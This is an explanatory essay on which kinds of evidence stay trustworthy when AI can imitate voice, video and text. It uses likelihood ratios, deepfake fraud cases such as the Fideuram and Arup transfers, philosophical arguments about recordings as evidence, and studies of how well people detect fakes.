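# Which evidence can still be trusted when AI can imitate voice, video and text

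## What gives evidence its weight

Verification means checking a claim before acting on it. A bank clerk checks a payment order, an editor checks a photograph, a court checks a contract, and the person in charge of an AI system checks the system's report on its own work. They all depend on verification channels, which are the routes by which evidence about a claim reaches someone, such as a phone call, a signed file, an entry in a register or a meeting. Generative AI, software that learns from existing recordings, images and texts how to produce new ones, has made some of these channels much easier to counterfeit and has had little effect on others. Sorting them requires a measure of what a piece of evidence is worth, and probability theory provides one.

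### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 100 is a hundred times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it gives the recipient no reason to believe or doubt the claim, however vivid it is. Evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

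Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a belief, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 4 to 1 mean four true cases for every false one, which is a probability of 80%. The rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a finance clerk receives an urgent payment request by phone, in the director's voice. The numbers here are invented for illustration. One such request in five is fraudulent, so before the clerk considers the voice, the odds are 4 to 1 that the request is genuine. If 99% of genuine callers sound right (a bad line or a heavy cold accounts for the rest) and only 1% of fraudsters do, the ratio of the two rates is 99. That raises the odds to 396 to 1, a 99.7% probability that the request is genuine. If 90% of fraudsters sound right, the ratio falls to 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, and the odds rise only to 4.4 to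 1. The probability is then 81%, compared with 80% before the clerk considered the voice.

| Fraudsters with the right voice | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the request is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 98% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 89% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 81% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 80% |

The genuine calls are the same in every row, and the clerk recognises the director's voice as well as ever. The voice becomes weaker evidence only because the denominator, the probability of hearing it when the request is false, rises towards the probability of hearing it when the request is true. Much of the loss comes while few fraudsters can imitate the voice. When one in ten can, about 98% of requests made in that voice are still genuine, but a clerk who trusts it pays a fraudster about once in 41 requests, up from once in 397.

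A voice that sounds wrong remains a good reason to refuse payment long after imitation has made a voice that sounds right a poor reason to pay. If 90% of fraudsters sound right, 10% still sound wrong, compared with 1% of genuine callers. A voice that sounds wrong therefore has a ratio of 0.1, which lowers the clerk's confidence that the caller is genuine from 80% to 29%.

Forensic scientists already use the same measure for recorded speech. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the long history of treating the voice as a kind of fingerprint and reject the comparison. An examiner should instead compare how probable the recordings are if one person made both with how probable they are if the questioned recording came from someone else in the relevant population. Similarity alone is not enough, since a feature that two recordings share is weak evidence if half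 the population shares it too. They also insist that the ratio is not the probability that the suspect spoke, which depends on the prior odds as well. In the payment example, a different fraud rate would change every figure in the last column but not the ratios.

Yang and colleagues point out that voice cloning adds an explanation for a close match that the older comparison left out. A generative system may have reproduced what it learned from the known speaker. This matters for automated checks too. They cite a speaker-recognition program with an equal error rate of 0.39% on a standard benchmark, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepted 0.39% of impostors and wrongly rejected 0.39% of genuine speakers. Taken at face value, an acceptance by that program has a likelihood ratio of about 255. But the false acceptance rate comes from the benchmark's own impostor trials, so it doesn't measure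 how often the program would accept a clone of the director's voice.

### Source, content and truth

Even if nobody could fake a voice, the clerk could not settle every question by recognizing one. Authenticity means that the evidence comes from the source it appears to come from. Integrity means that nobody has altered the content since it left that source. Truth means that the claims in the evidence are correct. People often confuse these three properties, but evidence can lack any one of them and still have the other two.

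A director deceived by a supplier can phone the clerk personally and read out a false account number. The call is authentic and unaltered, but the number is false. If a criminal gets into a supplier's correspondence and changes the payment instructions in a real invoice, the invoice loses its integrity. A fabricated photograph of a fire is worthless as evidence, even if the fire really happened.

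*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and the checks against them, describes a case from China in which a false report carried an accurate label. Someone published a video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, with a label saying that AI had generated it. No bridge had collapsed, and the authorities detained the publisher for spreading a false emergency. Missing labels are also easy to misread. An image without a recoverable watermark (a hidden signal that some generators embed in their output) may come from a camera or from a generator that adds no watermark, or it may be a copy that lost its watermark. The review also warns about generators that search the web before creating an image. They can put a real street sign or company emblem into a picture of an incident that never took place, so checking that the sign is correct does not show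 that the incident happened.

A likelihood ratio applies only to a particular claim. A signature on a file might have a ratio in the millions for the claim that the file came from a supplier, but a ratio near 1 for the claim that the supplier is owed the money.

### When two channels count as two

The natural response to a weak channel is to add another. If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two mediocre checks together make a good one. Independence here means that passing the first check doesn't change the chance of passing the second, both among fraudulent requests and among genuine ones.

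Suppose genuine requests always pass two checks, and one fraudster in ten can pass each. Each check then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If a fraudster's ability to pass one check is unrelated to their ability to pass the other, one in a hundred passes both, the combined ratio is 100, and the clerk's odds that a request is genuine rise from 4:1 to 400:1. If the same tenth of fraudsters can pass both, the second check adds nothing, so the combined ratio stays at 10 and the odds rise only to 40:1. In that case, a clerk who multiplied the two ratios would understate the risk of fraud roughly tenfold.

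Fraudsters exploited this gap in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a law firm then confirmed the instruction. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds that the chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised him, and that emails which seemed to come from the law firm then supplied the account details. Fideuram sent €95 million abroad, and about €36 million is still missing.

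One group of fraudsters was behind the message, the voice and the emails the chairman received, which appeared to come from two people at two organisations. Once the group had decided to send the message, the call and the emails were sure to follow, so their agreement with the message was very weak evidence that it was genuine. The fraudsters had also initiated all three contacts. If the chairman had called the chief executive himself, on a number he already had, they would have needed to control that line as well. They had also raised the prior odds that such a request would be genuine. Il Post reports that the message said technical problems kept Intesa from acting directly, and the sum was ordinary for operations of this kind at a firm managing €450 billion.

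The number of witnesses can mislead in the same way. *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video conference in 2024 with what looked like the chief financial officer and other senior executives, then transferred about HK$200 million in 15 transactions. An earlier message about a confidential transaction had made the employee suspicious, but the meeting dispelled those doubts. Several familiar faces that agree are strong evidence when each belongs to a separate person, but provide only about as much evidence as a single face when one group fabricates the whole meeting. For still pictures, Wu and colleagues note that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five characters consistent across scenes. They conclude that agreement between images made from the same references is weak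 corroboration.

### What current models can imitate

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and of defences, describes voice-cloning systems that need only a few seconds of recorded speech to preserve a speaker's timbre and rhythm. Voice conversion is better suited to live calls. A person speaks, and software replaces the voice while keeping the words, timing and emotion. Real-time systems now do this with a delay of under 100 milliseconds, according to Zhang and colleagues.

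AI can now imitate live video too. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that animates a single portrait for a video conversation. It predicts head and face movements from both parties' audio, a fifth of a second at a time, so the face also moves while the other person talks, and it copes with interruptions. A separate voice program supplies the speech. The model weights are public, and the system runs in real time on consumer graphics cards. Other models generate synchronised speech and video together. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) does this in real time for around a minute on one data-centre processor, and *OmniMate* (2026) generates gestures as well and keeps the same face and voice through a conversation of several turns. Some tools alter a real camera feed as it arrives. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey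 of video models, lists one, Vidu S2, that edits the feed frame by frame.

Forgers have more time with recorded material than in a live exchange, and they can discard failed attempts. Image generators can now produce legible text in many languages and change one part of a picture without altering the rest, so they can help forge invoices, notices and screenshots as well as photographs. Some run on the user's own computer, where no provider moderates their use.

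The evidence for fully automatic conversation is more mixed. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) found that people in live group text chats usually picked out the AI participants, though a notable share passed as human. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), listeners judged recorded conversations with nine voice systems. None passed, and listeners took them for human between 7% and 31% of the time. The systems dated from 2025, and the judgments were collected by September of that year. The systems failed on intonation, emotion and conversational manner. A fraudster who uses voice conversion supplies all three in person and needs the machine only to sound like someone else.

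### What a fake costs, and for whom

The clerk's 90% was a guess about who would take the trouble to make a fake. Almost anything can be faked with enough money and patience, so asking whether a voice can be faked is of limited use. The ratio depends on how much money and effort this opponent would need to make the fake, relative to what is at stake.

A rough condition makes the dependence visible. A fraud is worth attempting when

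p × G > c + r × L

where p is the chance of success, G the gain, c the cost of the forgery, r the chance of punishment and L the loss that punishment brings. Leave punishment aside for a moment. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a prize of €95 million justifies spending up to €95,000 on each attempt, and a €500 refund justifies fifty cents. A forgery that costs €1,000 is thus no threat to the refund desk and a serious one to the bank, though the technology is identical.

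Generative AI has sharply lowered c. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that many tools for making harmful synthetic content are free or cheap, need no technical expertise and can be used anonymously. Anonymity also lowers r. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that many institutions built their procedures for a world in which certain proofs, such as a matching voice or a plausible document, were expensive to fabricate and therefore informative. It recommends moving from "artifact-based trust", which rests on how a thing looks, to "process-based trust", which rests on how it was produced and transmitted.

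The recipient's stakes also matter. Suppose the clerk's payment is €10,000 and a reliable further check costs €100 in time and delay. If 1% of fraudsters can imitate the voice, skipping the check loses €25 on average, so the clerk should skip it. If 90% can, skipping it loses about €1,850. For a payment of €1 million, the check is worth making in both cases. Wu and colleagues also want the effort of verification to depend on the consequences of being wrong, which avoids needless checks on harmless pictures and small transactions.

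Evidence keeps its weight when its channel stays hard or risky to fake, however good imitation becomes. A secret agreed beforehand is hard to fake because the forger has to know something that no recording of the director contains. It works until somebody steals it or talks the holder into revealing it. Appearing in person is risky for an impostor, who must be in one place and can be followed or arrested. A record made before anyone had a reason to lie about it, such as a register entry, can be faked only by someone who corrupted its keeper or planned far ahead. A penalty works through r × L and deters only senders who can be identified and have something to lose. It belongs to the wider family of costly signals, which are acts that inform because a dishonest sender would lose more by them than they gain.

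The remaining property is that the evidence can be checked regardless of who supplies it. If a stranger claims that two large numbers multiply to a third, anyone can do the multiplication, so the stranger's identity, voice and motives don't matter. Few claims in ordinary life can be checked this way. For example, no calculation on the words of a payment request can show whether the director wants the money sent.

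## Whether recordings ever spoke for themselves

Many philosophers have thought that a photograph or film of an event is good evidence of it, no matter who took it, because a camera records what is in front of it rather than what the photographer believes. Deepfakes, realistic recordings fabricated with machine learning, have started a dispute about whether recordings are losing this value as evidence and whether they ever had it.

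A hypothetical thirty-second clip can illustrate the whole dispute. It shows a government minister at a dinner, promising a building contract to a party donor. In one version, an anonymous social media account posts the clip. In the other, a national broadcaster airs the same file and names two guests who sat at the table and confirm the promise.

### Fallis on false positives

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry, and he means genuine videos too. His definition comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal R carries the information that S when

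P(R | S) > P(R | not-S)

The signal must be more probable if S is true than if S is false, so its likelihood ratio must be above 1. The higher the ratio, the more information the signal carries.

The argument has two premises. Deepfakes make it more probable that a video of an event will exist even if the event never happened, and viewers cannot tell such videos from real ones. The second premise matters because two signals that look alike to a viewer carry the same information for that viewer. Genuine videos therefore become weaker evidence, as the director's voice did in the payment example. Fallis compares this to coral snakes, whose coloured bands warn predators of venom. Harmless snakes have evolved similar bands, and as these mimics multiply, the bands on a real coral snake become a less reliable sign of danger.

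Fakes can deprive people of knowledge as well as give them false beliefs. Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the debate, *Deepfakes*, explains that a viewer who suspects a fake may refuse to believe a genuine video, and that one who believes it anyway may have less justification for doing so. The second viewer can therefore lack knowledge even though their belief is true, a possibility that *Real Fakes* examines at length.

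Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, illustrate the argument with a video of a politician committing a crime. The video had a 90% chance of being true before deepfakes and a 50% chance afterwards. The odds fell from 9:1 to 1:1, so the likelihood ratio fell to a ninth of its old value. The video can still be useful evidence, because the ratio need not have fallen to 1. If only one in ten such accusations was true before anyone saw a video, the ratio fell from 81 to 9.

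How much the minister's clip loses as evidence depends on whether the signal is the video alone or the video together with its source. Fallis's conclusion concerns videos in general, but a viewer usually also sees where a clip comes from. The table below gives invented figures for how many dinners would lead to a clip of the minister making such a promise, out of 10,000 at which she made it and 10,000 at which she didn't.

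| Signal | Dinners with a promise | Dinners without a promise | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous post, before deepfakes | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Anonymous post, after deepfakes | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Broadcast with named witnesses, before deepfakes | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Broadcast with named witnesses, after deepfakes | 200 | 2 | 100 |

Both versions lose information, as Fallis predicts. But a forger can easily produce many anonymous posts, whereas a false broadcast also requires getting past the editors and recruiting or deceiving two guests. A viewer who treats all videos alike will distrust the broadcaster too much and the anonymous account too little.

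### What keeps signals honest

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept Fallis's measure and agree that deepfakes reduce the information in photographs and videos, but they deny that the loss is a serious threat. They borrow four explanations that biologists give for why animal signals survive even though mimics are common.

Some senders have little reason to lie. A nestling begs when it is hungry, and parent and nestling both benefit if the nestling survives. Likewise, the person who compiles a family album and the relatives who look at it all want pictures of what happened. Other signals are hard to fake because of how the sender is built. Funnel-web spiders compete for webs by shaking them, and the vibration depends on the spider's weight. A spider at a clear disadvantage retreats. An experimenter can make a light spider seem heavier by putting a weight on its back, but the spider cannot do this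 itself. Atencia-Linares and Artiga see a comparable constraint in the camera's automatic process, especially in daguerreotypes and Polaroids, which make it hard to combine several negatives in one print.

A signal can also be reliable because it is hard to fake. A peacock in poor condition cannot grow a splendid tail, and a convincing composite photograph takes more skill and time than a snapshot. Finally, animals and people punish cheats. Rhesus monkeys harass a companion that finds food and doesn't call to the others, and photojournalists face severe penalties for manipulating images.

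Generative AI has weakened one safeguard, the difficulty of faking a recording. In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga could still write that a convincing deepfake took editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and a large stock of footage. AVTR-1 can animate a face from a single portrait. A camera records automatically, but that is a reason to trust a file only for someone who knows a camera made it.

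Common interest and the threat of punishment are still reasons to trust a source, and they apply differently to the two versions of the minister's clip. The anonymous account may belong to her opponents, who gain if voters believe the clip whether or not it is true, and nobody can punish an account holder they cannot find. The broadcaster depends on its reputation, and the two guests vouched for the story under their own names, so they could be held responsible if it is false.

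Atencia-Linares and Artiga also consider how much harm it does to be fooled, and argue that most manipulated pictures do little. They compare these pictures to flowers without pollen. Insects keep visiting flowers even though many have none, because a wasted visit does them little harm. If the false flowers were carnivorous, a few might be enough to keep the insects away. A clip that could bring down a minister would do more harm if it were fake than most manipulated pictures do, so the average reliability of videos is a poor guide to how far anyone should trust it.

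### Rini's backstop

Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that relying on testimony, meaning what other people tell us, is reasonable partly because speakers who prove insincere or incompetent damage their reputations. Recordings help enforce the norms of sincerity and competence, so she calls them an epistemic backstop ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge).

Sometimes a recording corrects testimony after the fact. In 1974, President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. In 2018, Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Rini thinks deterrence matters more. People describe an event more carefully when they know it may have been recorded.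 In 2017, President Trump hinted that he might have tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had dismissed. He produced none, but many observers believed Comey all the more, since Comey had surely known that tapes might exist.

A recording can check testimony only if it carries more authority than the testimony does. Rini's argument therefore also depends on recordings being a different kind of evidence, an idea she takes from the philosophy of photography. After visiting the temple of Concordia in Sicily, she thought Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of it looked wrong. A photograph confirmed that she was right. Klenze had shifted the view to improve his composition. Someone who learns from a painting relies on the painter's skill and honesty, much as they would rely on a speaker's. A photograph, on this account, gives something closer to seeing the temple. Cavedon-Taylor's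 survey quotes a related point from the philosopher Richard Moran. A photograph keeps its value as evidence even if the photographer turns out not to be presenting it as a true record, whereas an utterance gives a reason for belief only because the speaker presents it as true.

Deepfakes threaten the backstop by causing what Rini calls backstop crises, in which a recording ought to settle a public dispute but someone plausibly dismisses it as a fake and so benefits from the liar's dividend. Such a crisis can occur without anyone believing a fake. After enough of them, Rini expects people to treat recordings as just another form of testimony, only as reliable as whoever made them. People could then no longer use recordings to correct what others say, and speakers would have less reason to be careful. She calls these consequences speculative and thinks they may apply only to public events,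 since few people expect anyone to record their conversations at home.

Gabon came close to such a crisis in late 2018. President Ali Bongo, who had been out of public view since a stroke, appeared in a video that some opponents called a deepfake. Rini thinks the video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

By her argument, the minister's clip is no longer an independent check on the two guests. Before deepfakes, it would have exposed them if they had misremembered or invented the promise. Now the clip's credibility depends on the guests vouching for it. The people behind the broadcast still make it much better evidence than the anonymous post.

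### The history of faked photographs

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects the premise that recordings ever gave people knowledge without reliance on others. He compares recordings with instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed and maintained it, even if they never meet. A viewer likewise depends on a practice of making, editing and publishing recordings, and a recording deserves belief to the extent that the people involved follow suitable norms. If he is right, deepfakes add to the violations of these norms that have always occurred, so the loss is one of degree, as it is for Fallis, and not a change in the kind of evidence recordings provide.

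Much of his evidence comes from the historians Mia Fineman and Andie Tucher. Early photographers struggled to capture a landscape without overexposing the sky, so they combined separate negatives and often used the same sky in several pictures. William Mumler sold double exposures as photographs of spirits, and after his trial in 1869 the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again. After the defeat of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors in scenes of atrocity, replaced their heads with those of Communards, and labelled the pictures with names and dates. Film-makers staged cavalry charges for footage of the Spanish-American War of 1898 and used toy boats for the naval battles.

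Newspapers altered photographs too. Until the 1880s, most of the photographs they printed were copies made by hand, many of them embellished, and printers kept retouching after new methods let them reproduce photographs directly. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine remarked that everybody faked. But by then journalists were building a professional identity around reporting facts, and "fake", once a neutral word for a technique, had become an insult. News photographers adopted the same standard and used the word against colleagues who manipulated their pictures. Fakes still appeared, such as the staged composites that the *New York Evening Graphic* printed in the 1920s, but the new norms gave readers a reason to trust documentary photographs, which the camera alone had never done.

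Rini anticipated part of this objection. She discusses the fairy photographs that fooled Arthur Conan Doyle in 1920 and the work of Stalin's retouchers, and gives several reasons why deepfakes are worse. Moving pictures grip viewers more than stills do. Forgers can flood the public with conflicting videos. People also use video to check doubtful photographs, so a loss of trust in video would reduce trust in photographs too.

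Trust in recordings also depends on how quickly they can be forged. In 2016, a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that none of the many cameras present had captured the incident. Reporters then found two videos of it, from different angles. The videos were convincing because hardly anyone believed that a forger could produce a matching pair at short notice, an assumption that no longer holds with current generators.

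The history shows that people came to trust news photographs while knowing that photographers could fake them, so faking alone doesn't destroy a kind of evidence. But restoring that trust depended on professionals who had reputations to protect. The broadcaster in the example belongs to such a profession, but a norm against fakes has much less influence on people who post anonymously. Habgood-Coote's proposals include making "deepfake" a term of criticism, closing forums and taking down open-source tools, though takedowns don't remove copies already on people's own computers. He also stressed how unconvincing most deepfakes looked at the time. Current systems make more convincing ones, but his argument about norms doesn't depend on how deepfakes look.

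### The source as guarantor

Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, draws on a thought experiment that predates deepfakes. The philosopher Barry Stroud imagined a man who wakes in a locked room full of television screens. The man can check whether the screens agree with one another, but not whether they match the world outside. Even if the pictures are live, he cannot know it. Most people are in a milder version of his position when they watch videos of distant events, and agreement between videos is less helpful now that a forger can generate any number of consistent ones.

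Stroud meant the room as an analogy for Descartes's doubt about whether our perceptions match reality. Descartes answered that a perfect God would not allow systematic deception. Harris notes that philosophers widely regard this answer as circular, but he too relies on an outside guarantor. He argues that a trustworthy source can guarantee a video's accuracy, though nothing inside the video can.

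The minister's clip resembles Harris's own example. He considers a video from a reputable news organisation powerful evidence, but footage shared only by an anonymous account limited evidence, however realistic it looks. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise argues that believability depends on more than technical quality. Harris adds that viewers always needed to consider the source, because anyone could slow footage down or present it in a false context long before deepfakes.

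A broadcaster is a weaker guarantor than Descartes's God, because it can make mistakes and viewers can trust the wrong one, as Harris concedes. The named guests help because reporters from other organisations can question them. A forger can copy a logo as easily as a face, so viewers also need to check that the clip came from the broadcaster.

Rini and her critics would all rank the broadcast above the anonymous post, but they disagree about how much the post would have been worth as evidence twenty years ago. Rini's own examples give her less support than she needs. Nixon had installed the recording system himself and handed over the tape, and a reporter recorded Fukuda while interviewing him. In both cases the public knew where the recording came from, which probably accounts for some of the effect that Rini attributes to the recording itself.

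Her argument about deterrence holds up better. In 2010, a minister at a dinner had reason to fear that any stranger in the room might record the conversation on a phone. If anonymous recordings no longer convince anyone, the minister has to fear only the guests who would vouch for a recording under their own names.

They also differ over whether a backstop has to be a special kind of evidence. Rini thinks it does, but Habgood-Coote suggests that different sources of testimony might check one another instead. The broadcaster and the two guests can do this for the minister's clip if they are independent and no one person has deceived all three.

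### Fake barns and safe beliefs

A viewer who believes a genuine clip may still not know that what it shows is true. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (Matthews, 2023) bases this argument on a well-known case in epistemology, the study of knowledge. Henry is driving through countryside full of façades that look like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true and his eyesight is good, but most epistemologists deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade. They explain this with a principle called safety, under which a true belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.

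Matthews adapts the barn example to medical scans. A radiologist correctly judges that a scan shows no tumour, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to the other scans in the batch. He could easily have picked one of the altered scans and formed a false belief in the same way. Online videos seem to put viewers in a similar position. If they could easily have seen a convincing fake instead, their true beliefs from genuine videos are unsafe and do not count as knowledge.

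Epistemologists disagree about how many fakes it takes to undermine knowledge from video. On Duncan Pritchard's account of safety, one may be enough. Pritchard asks how much the world would have to differ for a belief to be false, and he does not measure that difference by probability. Winning a lottery is very improbable, but a world in which a losing ticket wins is very similar to ours. A single sophisticated fake that a person could easily have come across can therefore undermine everything they believe from online videos. Matthews sees this sweeping scepticism as a problem for Pritchard, because people depend so heavily on video. He also considers John Greco's account, which requires only that a person's ability produce true beliefs "almost always" in the relevant environment. On that account, one fake among thousands leaves knowledge intact.

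Pritchard's account differs from Fallis's here, since one fake among a million videos would barely change Fallis's likelihood ratio. Both Pritchard and Greco would say that a viewer lacks knowledge if they trust the minister's clip from an anonymous post in a feed full of good fakes. If the clip was broadcast, whether the viewer knows depends on why they believe it. If they believe it because it looks real, a fake could have looked the same. If they believe it because this broadcaster found two guests to confirm it, the belief is unsafe only if those checks could easily have failed.

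Matthews doubts that trusted sources can preserve people's ability to gain knowledge from video, because viewers find it increasingly hard to tell genuine footage from fakes and may lose trust in all video. But a viewer who relies on the broadcaster's checks doesn't need to spot a fake by eye.

The barn case is open to dispute. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) mentions studies in which non-specialists were more willing than epistemologists to say that the person looking at the real barn knows what it is. An editor deciding whether to run the clip also doesn't have to settle whether it provides knowledge, but does need to judge how likely it is to be fake and the consequences of a mistake.

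### Cavedon-Taylor's dilemma about elections

Rini fears that the damage will reach democratic politics. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, calls this the pessimistic view and defines it as the claim that deepfakes will harm democratic procedures, chiefly elections. He argues that the view is flawed whether it concerns current or future deepfakes. If it concerns current ones, their lack of significant impact on recent elections refutes it. If it concerns future ones, it rests on the mistaken assumption that deepfakes must become completely indistinguishable from recordings before they can disrupt elections, and it ignores audio deepfakes, which already are indistinguishable.

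His evidence about past elections includes an analysis of attempts to influence voters in ten countries during 2023, which found little effect on the outcomes. He contrasts this with the serious harm that deepfake pornography has already done to women. On realism, he notes that people share videos after a quick look on a small screen, and that even a fake nobody believes can link a candidate to something damaging.

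The dilemma is less decisive against Rini than it looks. She describes a slow change in which people become less careful about what they say, and election results are a poor measure of that. She also expected fakes to become more numerous, not just more realistic. Dozens of conflicting clips of the minister's dinner could confuse voters in a way that one clip could not, even if none was more realistic than today's fakes.

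Cavedon-Taylor makes a separate, gloomier argument, which he calls a catch-22. Deepfakes may do little harm now because voters already discount much of what they encounter in politics. If reforms made politicians more truthful, voters would probably become more trusting, and forgers could gain more by exploiting that trust. Deepfakes would then be a reason against making politics more honest, although other reasons could outweigh it. He offers this only as a possibility. The argument assumes that greater trust in politicians would make voters more willing to believe political information in general. If voters came to trust broadcasters more but anonymous accounts no more than before, reform would not help forgers who post anonymously.

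## What people and software can tell from the recording itself

No broadcaster vouches for an anonymous clip, so viewers can judge it only by what they see and hear. To test how well people do this, researchers give them a mixture of real and generated recordings and ask which are which. Two results matter: the share of real recordings that people call real, and the share of fakes that they call fake. A single accuracy figure can hide a large gap between the two. For example, someone who calls every recording fake identifies all the fakes and none of the real recordings, but still scores 50% if half the recordings are real.

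### Tests with speech

The largest test with speech is an online game, described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about whether clips were real or fake, hearing one clip at a time with unlimited replays. About half the clips were real, and the rest came from 138 systems that turn text into speech or one voice into another. An earlier edition in 2021 had 472 players and used fakes from 13 systems. Between the two editions, players' accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

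In 2026, players called 64.1% of real clips real, but they also called 28.8% of fakes real. A "real" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 64.1 / 28.8, or 2.2, down from 2.7 in 2021. The finance clerk in the earlier example started with an 80% probability that a payment request was genuine. If a typical player listened to the call and judged the voice real, that probability would rise to 90%. A "fake" verdict would lower it to 67%, so the request would still be twice as likely to be genuine as fraudulent.

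Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in fakes about as well as before but have grown more sceptical of all recordings. Greater scepticism alone would have led players to call more clips of both kinds fake, which would have raised their score on fakes. That score fell slightly, so players also became worse at telling real clips from fake ones. Some of the change may be due to the material, since some of the real clips in 2026 came from a collection newer than the first study. The players were also volunteers who had found the game online.

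*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used speech closer to what a fraud victim hears. Twenty-two Americans listened to the openings of 16 scam calls, eight recorded by human speakers and eight produced from the same scripts by a commercial voice program. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Picking at random among the three possible answers, one of which was "unsure", would score 33%. The authors describe the listeners' score as below chance, but they counted "unsure" as wrong. The study's measure of sensitivity is a better guide. It was about zero, which means the listeners could not tell the two kinds of voice apart, so their verdicts had a ratio of about 1. This is a rough estimate because the study had so few listeners and only two human and two artificial voices.

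### Tests with pictures and video

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people real and AI-generated photographs of the kind used in consumer disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Participants correctly identified 64.2% of the real photographs and 65.4% of the fakes. They caught only 48.5% of the fakes from the most convincing generator, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, a rate the paper calls indistinguishable from chance.

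The right baseline here is 35.8%, not 50%, because the same people called 35.8% of real photographs fake. If they had been unable to tell Google's pictures from real ones, they would have called about the same share of those fake. They called Google's pictures fake 1.4 times as often as real ones, so their "fake" verdicts still carried a little information.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, silent five-second clips of one person speaking. The viewers recognised 76.0% of the real videos but only 52.6% of fakes from seven recent generators. The same viewers recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections. The hardest fakes to recognise came from Lightricks' LTX 2.3 model when it started from the first frame of a real video. Viewers called 25.2% of those clips fake, which the researchers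 rightly compare with the 24.0% of real videos that viewers also called fake.

Clips generated from a still picture were the easiest to catch in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025). The 87 viewers spotted 79% of them but only 43% of the clips generated from text alone, and they correctly identified 64% of real footage. The study used only six clips per technique and an earlier Lightricks model. The contrast with *DF26* suggests that rules of thumb about which fakes look wrong don't last long.

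The table converts the results into likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a "real" verdict supports the claim that the recording is real and how strongly a "fake" verdict supports the claim that it is fake.

| Material | Real called real | Fakes called fake | Ratio of a "real" verdict | Ratio of a "fake" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2021 (Müller and Choong) | 72.7% | 72.9% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
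| Speech, 2026 (Müller and Choong) | 64.1% | 71.2% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Speech from commercial services, 2026 | 64.1% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Photographs, six generators (Tan and colleagues) | 64.2% | 65.4% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Photographs, best generator | 64.2% | 48.5% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Video, seven generators (Shykula and colleagues) | 76.0% | 52.6% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Video, LTX 2.3 from a real first frame | 76.0% | 25.2% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
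| Video generated from text (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 43% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports a study by Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University that tested images, video, audio and text together. The 1,783 participants, who included judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 items as genuine or fake and did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. Legal training made no difference. The large number of participants makes the result precise for these 28 items, but with only about seven items per medium, a few odd-looking genuine videos could push the video score below 50%. The result therefore doesn't show that people would do better by reversing their verdicts.

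The studies differ on whether people are more accurate when they are more confident. Participants in the Florida State study were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. In the study of photographs, accuracy rose from about 30% for answers given with low confidence to 82% for those given with the highest. A judge or claims handler cannot know which pattern applies to a particular person.

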